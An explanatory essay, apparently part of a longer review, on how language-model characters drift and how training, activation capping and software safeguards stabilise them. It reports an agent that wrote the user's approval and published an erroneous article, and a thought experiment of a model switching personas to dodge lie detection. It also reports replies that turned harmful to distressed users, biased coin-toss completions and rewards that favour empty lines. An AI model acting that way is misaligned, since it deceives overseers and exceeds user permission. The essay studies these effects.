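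The patient is the best test of drift. As conversations lengthened from 10 to 60 turns, the untrained model's score fell from 0.74 to 0.57, and the PPO model's from 0.95 to 0.88. PPO reduced the decline but didn't stop it. The PPO figures come from about ten new conversations at each length, and these used existing personas, so they don't show how well the model would play a person it wasn't trained on.

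All the trained models were instruction-tuned. Abdulhai and colleagues partly blame the cheerfulness these models learn in post-training for simulated patients who recover after a few turns. A base model shouldn't have that habit, so training it with the same reward might involve correcting less cheerfulness but more stray web code.

### What the reward leaves out

The judge's verdicts are noisier than the agreement figures suggest. In one printed tutoring conversation, the judge explains that all five of the student's lines fit his learning style, but three of the explanations end in "YES", the answer that marks a contradiction, and the conversation scores 0.4. In another, the judge writes that three of the five lines contradict the student's background, yet the conversation scores a perfect 1.0. A model trained on this reward learns the judge's habits as well as the student's character.

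A subtler cost is variety. The spread of simulated people's answers $a$ to a question has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(a \mid z)\right] + \operatorname{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[a \mid z]\right)$$

Each simulated person's answers vary from one asking to the next, and people also differ from each other. A method that steadies people should reduce the first kind of variation without changing the second. The consistency scores don't compare people with each other, so if every simulated landlady always answers 3, they all score as perfectly steady. The Wasserstein distance used for the backstories would reveal the problem.

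The reward favors lines that reveal little, because a line that reveals nothing can't contradict anything. In a printed conversation with a perfect score, a social-work student called Anaís makes five remarks, all about food bringing people together, and three of them mention bridging cultural gaps. When Abdulhai and colleagues compared untrained models, Llama's dialogue was richer than Mistral's but scored lower, which they describe as a possible trade-off between richness and stability.

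The study didn't measure how much the simulated people differed from each other after training. General ability hardly changed, with a win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, of 22.9 per cent before training and 21.8 per cent after. A GPT-4o mini judge gave the trained patient only 40 per cent for adaptivity and 35 per cent for informativeness, but the paper reports no scores for the untrained model, so training may not have caused the low scores.

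Kang and colleagues, who favour leaving the base model's distribution alone, cite a study in which training a model on a judge's rewards lowered the probability it gave to what real people had said. They attribute this to judging replies one at a time, because a simulator that always gives the most human-seeming reply will score higher than real people, who sometimes give odd ones. They propose, but haven't tested, a classifier that compares whole collections of real and simulated replies, so that it can detect when the simulator's replies are too alike. The researcher would retrain the classifier after every update to the simulator.

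Backstories mostly avoid this problem, since each is sampled separately at temperature 1 and narrows the possibilities for only one person. Fine-tuning on real speakers' transcripts and selection by a second model are intermediate cases, depending on how varied the transcripts are and how strictly the second model selects.

The remaining problem is that both measures penalize characters who change for a reason. The prompt-to-line judge scores each line without the conversation around it. If a letter from her son has made Mrs Pell talkative, the judge marks down her talkative lines because they don't match the description of a quiet woman. The line-to-line measure does use the conversation, but it counts every contradiction, even when the character has a reason to change. Suppose that in the third of her ten lines Mrs Pell refuses ever to sell the house, and that after the letter she mentions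 the sale in each of her last four. Those four lines conflict with the third, so she scores 5 out of 9. Ethan, who was wrong from the start, could score 1 if his lines didn't contradict each other.

Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of identity is narrow and static and may penalise justified shifts in tone or perspective, and they leave character evolution to future work. Kang and colleagues point to diaries and journals as training data in which the same writer changes over months or years. They are now trying to simulate change in a person by having models write daily entries.

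## Is the trained Assistant a more stable character?

Reinforcement learning made a simulated therapy patient more stable, and developers do something similar to every chatbot on a much larger scale. They start with a base model that can write many characters and train it on the lines of one, the Assistant. In some respects the Assistant is the most stable character that language models produce, as expected if training stabilizes a character. But it also drifts, and its preferences appear in other speakers' lines.

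### One character out of many

In what Marks and colleagues call the persona selection model, a network learns during pre-training to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, and users of the finished chatbot mostly interact with that character. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter summary, describes the Assistant as pure role-play before post-training and as a more tailored, but still enacted and human-like, character afterwards.

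Post-training puts nearly all the starting weight in the mixture of speakers on one sort of speaker. That should help against drift, just as the word "suture" hardly mattered when the chance that the speaker was a surgeon started at 1 in 10,000. But the other speakers are still in the network, and enough evidence could shift weight back to them.

Two other results fit this account. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used checkpoints from early in pre-training to extract directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. The same directions still steered those traits after post-training. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model only on third-person stories about human characters. The stories gave no direct evidence about the Assistant, but the Assistant still took on traits of the characters it resembled.

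Post-training adds something new, though. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which less than 1 per cent of a model's features were specific to the post-trained version, and they say such features often concern refusals or the chat format. They are unsure whether much heavier post-training will make their account less useful. Heavier post-training may teach the network more new things, which would remove one reason to expect the account to hold, but they hadn't noticed it becoming less useful during 2025.

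They also leave open whether anything besides the Assistant steers the output. On what they call the operating-system view, the network only runs the simulation, and any goals belong to the characters in it. On the router view, post-training adds a simple mechanism that picks which character answers.

A thought experiment shows how training could build in a router, a mechanism that switches between characters. Suppose a model can write Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Developers train it to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to write an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. From outside, that switch would look like the accidental ones in base-model rollouts.

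### Recognising its own text

A base model continues its own text much as it would anyone else's. G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models, by contrast, have three to four times lower entropy on text they are producing themselves than on other text.

To isolate the effect of authorship, researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B Instruct answers to the same twenty prompts, some written by Llama itself and some by four other chat models. The entropy of its predictions was lowest on its own answers, whether they appeared in the Assistant's turn, in the user's turn or in plain text. To check whether Llama's prose was simply more predictable, the researchers had all five models read one another's answers. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The base version of Llama showed no such gap on the same texts.

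The size of the effect depends on the model and the comparison. G. and Lindsey's abstract gives the three-to-four-fold figure for models of all sizes, but in the experiment with matched prompts, models of about 2 billion parameters showed essentially no gap. At 70 billion the gap was between 0.1 and 0.4 nats (the unit of entropy when logarithms are natural). The gap is much larger between Llama's own chat replies, with a median entropy of 0.02 nats, and web text, with 1.74. A model would have an entropy of 0.02 nats if it gave one token a probability of about 99.7 per cent, and 1.74 nats if it chose evenly among about six tokens. But the chat replies and the web text differ in format and kind of text as well as in author.

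In OLMo 3 32B, the effect first appeared with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example replies, but only inside the Assistant's turn. Elsewhere, the fine-tuned model was less certain about its own text than about other models' text. Training on pairs of better and worse replies extended the effect to the user's turn and to plain text, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers widened it. G. and Lindsey were surprised that example replies and ranked pairs were enough, because neither requires the model to practise on its own output.

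This confidence could reduce drift by making out-of-character words rarer. If each token has a 0.1 per cent chance of being a slip, as assumed earlier, 86 per cent of 2,000-token rollouts contain at least one slip. If that chance fell to a quarter, in proportion to the entropy, the share would be 39 per cent. In the chat format, entropy also falls after a word with an ordinary level of surprise, so the Assistant may become more settled as a reply goes on.

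G. and Lindsey did not test whether any of this keeps a character stable. Grammar nearly determines many of the tokens in a sentence, so average entropy could fall a lot while the few words that reveal character stay as hard to predict as before.

The effect might also stabilize the wrong character. When G. and Lindsey had Llama write text as one of eight personas and read it as the same or a different one, entropy was lowest when the two matched, and lowest of all for the default Assistant. So a model that has drifted into a different role may also continue that role with some confidence. Agents also read a lot of text they didn't write, such as files and command results, and G. and Lindsey didn't test conversations of that kind.

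One could directly test whether recognising its own replies affects the Assistant's drift by running a long conversation twice, once with the model's own earlier replies in the context and once with another model's replies in their place. If the Assistant changed less with its own replies, recognising them would be a plausible reason.

### Settling on an answer in advance

In the game of twenty questions, a chatbot had not settled on an object when the game began. G. and Lindsey's other experiments suggest that a post-trained model sometimes does settle on something before it writes. They gave Llama eight open-ended prompts, such as a request to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and sampled fifty answers to each. The post-trained version concentrated on fewer topics than the base version on every prompt.

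They then told the post-trained model to answer a question and report whether someone else had written the opening of its answer. In some runs, they replaced the activations stored for an open question with those from a specific one, such as a question about haggis. The model had chosen its own topic, but after the change it reported that the opening wasn't its own. The change produced this false report for all eight prompts, though not at every point where they tried it.

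The model compares what it wrote with an intention stored in its activations, so a mistake in the output need not change that intention. But if the question the intention came from drops out of the context window, those activations are lost too.

### A coin that lands on the preferred side

The Assistant's preferences can also affect text it isn't supposed to be writing. In the coin-toss experiment by Marks and colleagues, the toss decides which of two tasks the model must do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish the human's sentence with the side that gave it the preferred task, while its base model stayed near even odds. The fifty versions of the test pair each of five preferred tasks with each of five dispreferred ones and assign heads and tails both ways, so a general preference for the word "heads" can't explain the bias.

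Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The network itself may have acquired preferences that resemble the Assistant's. It may have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would like. Or the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, including the lines of other speakers.

Leakage would make the Assistant steadier but the other characters less distinct from it. A Mrs Pell written by a model with leakage would start with some of the Assistant's manners, which would come from the model and not from another character's influence. Leakage would also fit Kang and colleagues' tests, where instruction-tuned models playing travellers listed several wishes at once in an organised way.

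A variation of the experiment could narrow down the cause. Two characters in an ordinary story could toss a coin over the same pair of tasks, with no chat format and no AI that will have to do the work. If the bias disappeared, it would probably depend on the Assistant having to do the task next. If it remained, the model would be favouring outcomes the Assistant prefers even in stories without the Assistant.

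### The Assistant as a position

*The Assistant Axis* looks for the Assistant character in the model's activations. The researchers chose 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and wrote five instructions for playing each one. They asked the same 240 questions under each instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role, and discarded the answers in which a judge model found no sign of the role. They then averaged the activations over each role's remaining answers to get a vector for that role. The axis is the difference between the vector for the model's default behaviour and the average vector for the roles it fully played.

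They did this for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, all post-trained. In each model, the roles differed most along a direction close to this axis, with evaluators and consultants near the Assistant and bards, ghosts and hermits at the far end. Pushing the activations away from the Assistant made the models more likely to claim to have lived a human life. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the company that made it. After the push, it said it was born in São Paulo.

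The axis appears to exist before post-training. When the researchers pushed two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, towards its Assistant end, completions of "My job is to" more often described therapists and consultants and less often a religious purpose. In a base model, the direction seems to represent helpful professionals, and post-training seems to add that the character is an AI. The researchers took the axis from the post-trained versions, so the test shows that base models respond to it but is only indirect evidence that they use it when writing a character on their own.

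The drift experiment used three other models to play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The Assistant moved only slightly during coding and writing help. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, it moved much further towards the other end, whichever model played the user.

The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. The researchers conclude that the latest message matters more than where the model was before. That would make the Assistant easier to recover than a character in a base-model story, whose every slip remains as evidence of what the character is like. In one conversation that began with a criminal role, ordinary how-to questions brought Qwen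 back towards the Assistant, and it then refused a harmful request in half of the runs.

However, the regression doesn't separate the effect of the latest message from the effect of the conversation's subject. A message about grief is also a sign that the whole conversation is therapy-like, and replies in those conversations sit low on the axis anyway, so some of the message's predictive power may come from the subject. Repeating the analysis within one subject, with the previous position on the axis as a second predictor, would separate the two.

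### What capping does and what it costs

The researchers' remedy is activation capping. At each token, the software measures how far the activation $h$ extends along the axis $v$, and if this falls below a threshold $\tau$, it pushes the activation back up:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Suppose $v$ has length one and the threshold is 5. If an activation's component along $v$ is 3, the method adds 2 units of $v$ to raise it to 5. If the component is 8, the activation is unchanged. The method worked only when applied to several neighbouring layers, and the best settings used 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

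Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent on 1,100 prompts that push a model into a harmful persona. Without capping, 65 to 88 per cent of responses were harmful, depending on the model, so a cut of that size would still leave between a quarter and just over a third harmful. Scores on four ordinary tests, covering instructions, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence, did not fall overall, and a few rose slightly. But the researchers picked the best of many settings by these same measures, which makes the results look better than they otherwise would.

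In replays of conversations with distressed or deluded users, the capped models suggested contact with other people where the original models had encouraged isolation. The replays kept the users' messages fixed, so they show better replies at each step but not how the users would have responded to them.

The capping threshold is about the Assistant's average position, so capping must also alter many ordinary replies. None of the four tests involves writing fiction. Requests for a particular authorial voice were among the messages that moved models away from the Assistant, so capping would affect that kind of writing. Capping a base model as it writes the lodger's story might make Mrs Pell steadier by turning her into a helpful consultant.

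### After a long coding session

Coding barely moved the Assistant in those 15-turn conversations. *ContextEcho* tested real coding-agent sessions that ran to thousands of steps. It copied a session at several points, added an unrelated question to each copy, and discarded the copy after the answer. For comparison, it asked the same question after meaningless filler with the same length and turn structure. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the default Assistant.

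One question was about the model's favourite programming language. A typical answer after filler was that it had no favourite, but the same model named Python after the coding session. Of 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower after the session than after filler. The table gives a selection.

| Model | Score after filler | Score after coding session | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
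| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

Llama and Opus 4.1 both dropped by almost nothing, but Llama sounds like the default Assistant in both conditions and Opus 4.1 in neither. Opus 4.1 therefore had little room to fall, so its small drop isn't evidence of a steadier character. Newer models differ just as much. In an extension from September 2026, Opus 5 dropped by 1.20 points and GPT-6 by almost nothing.

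Whether such an answer is a change of character depends on how character is defined. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and allows the same person to be formal at work and casual with friends. An Assistant that names Python after hours of debugging could therefore be the same character in a more relaxed setting. *ContextEcho* measures only the manner of the replies and makes no claim about an underlying persona.

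The measured size also depends on the judge. When the researchers repeated the test on 57 sessions with a newer Claude model, the average drop was 0.165 points, but five judges from different model families disagreed about whether the average change was a drop or a rise. They agreed more on the ranking of models, and every judge placed the same two above two others. The shift doesn't seem to build up gradually, since it was already present at the earliest checkpoint and declined mildly afterwards. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had a similar effect, so the shift seems to come from real coding work in general.

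*ContextEcho* also can't show whether the Assistant is more stable when it recognises its own text. In the main comparison, all 23 models read the same transcript from a Claude session. A model from another company was therefore continuing Claude's replies under its own label, the condition in which G. and Lindsey found higher entropy. How far each model drifts on its own replies remains untested.

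An insertion of about 78 tokens brought nearly every model's score close to the maximum. It reminds the model that it is an AI with no aesthetic preferences, then demonstrates a one-line answer. The questions include one about which code the model finds most beautiful, so the reminder nearly supplies the expected reply. A neutral insertion with the same structure worked just as well on output formats that the demonstration hadn't covered.

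### Two Assistants in conversation

When two chatbots talk to each other, how well each keeps its own style depends on the model and its partner. Ko and Geiping found that debates between copies of one model each settled into that model's own style. They also paired different models and measured how far each moved towards its partner. A score of 0 means that a model ended where it does when debating itself, and 1 means that it ended where its partner does when debating itself.

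Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, at 0.27 on average over five partners. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67, but the published pairings include only one partner for it, GPT-4o mini, so the evidence that it is easily led comes from a single pairing. Over all 17 pairings, the two models ended about 24 per cent closer together than their separate styles would suggest. They also moved roughly three-quarters or more of the distance between the two styles in directions unrelated to the partner. Some of that movement must be ordinary variation between runs.

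Ko and Geiping gave the models a questionnaire on the debate topic after each turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutrality whichever side they were assigned. GPT models told to oppose a proposal sometimes came to support it, while Grok kept a strong position throughout.

Even when it has not been given a role to play, a trained Assistant may drift into behaviour its developers never intended. Ko and Geiping describe Anthropic's 2025 report on conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4. In more than 90 per cent of them, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. This pattern is stable in the sense that it recurs, but the copies did not stay in character as assistants.

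Post-training also makes some models more responsive to a persona in the prompt. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measured how much persona attributes shift a model's answers. In OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, although differences by gender shrank. Supervised fine-tuning was also the stage that first made the model recognise its own replies.

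### Safeguards for an agent

An agent is a chatbot whose software treats some of its lines as commands to do things like edit a file or publish a page. Its developers can try to make the character who writes those lines more stable, or they can control the text that the character responds to. Each approach deals with failures that the other misses.

Post-training and activation capping act on the character after pre-training, but developers can also start earlier. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* argues that an Assistant assembled from fragments of many speakers may inherit values that nobody chose, so it shapes the character from pre-training onwards. Marks and colleagues cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the pre-training text made the eventual assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of badly behaved ones made it behave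 worse.

None of this would have prevented the January incident in which a coding agent wrote the user's approval and then published an article with its errors still in it. The Assistant could have been perfectly loyal, since the approval was in its input. The failure was in the surrounding text. Software can prevent this by accepting approval only from the channel through which the user types, however convincing the transcript looks. A program should also toss the coin, read the clock or run the command and then insert the result, since the coin-toss experiment gives a reason not to let a post-trained model write such results itself.

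Sometimes the model stops playing the Assistant altogether. Marks and colleagues sent Claude Opus 4.5 a user message containing only "{prompt}", a placeholder that programmers use to mark where a real message should go. The model replied with the rest of a Python script that calls a chatbot, because the placeholder made the exchange look like part of that script. A program that fails to fill in its template would send the same message, and checking for unfilled placeholders is simpler than training the Assistant to handle them.

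Controlling the text also misses some failures. In the conversations with distressed users, every line was correctly labelled and nothing needed filtering out, yet the replies became harmful as the Assistant drifted. Capping or better training is the relevant safeguard against that drift. Neither approach clearly covers a router. A check for signs of lying would find nothing in Bob, who really doesn't know about the Olympics, and the transcript would contain no false label.

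Repeating the Assistant's instructions is an example of both approaches, because it changes the text to steady the character. It depends on the model giving the repeated words enough weight, as the reminders to the simulated student did. A software rule that the user must click to publish doesn't depend on that, and it holds whichever character the model is writing.
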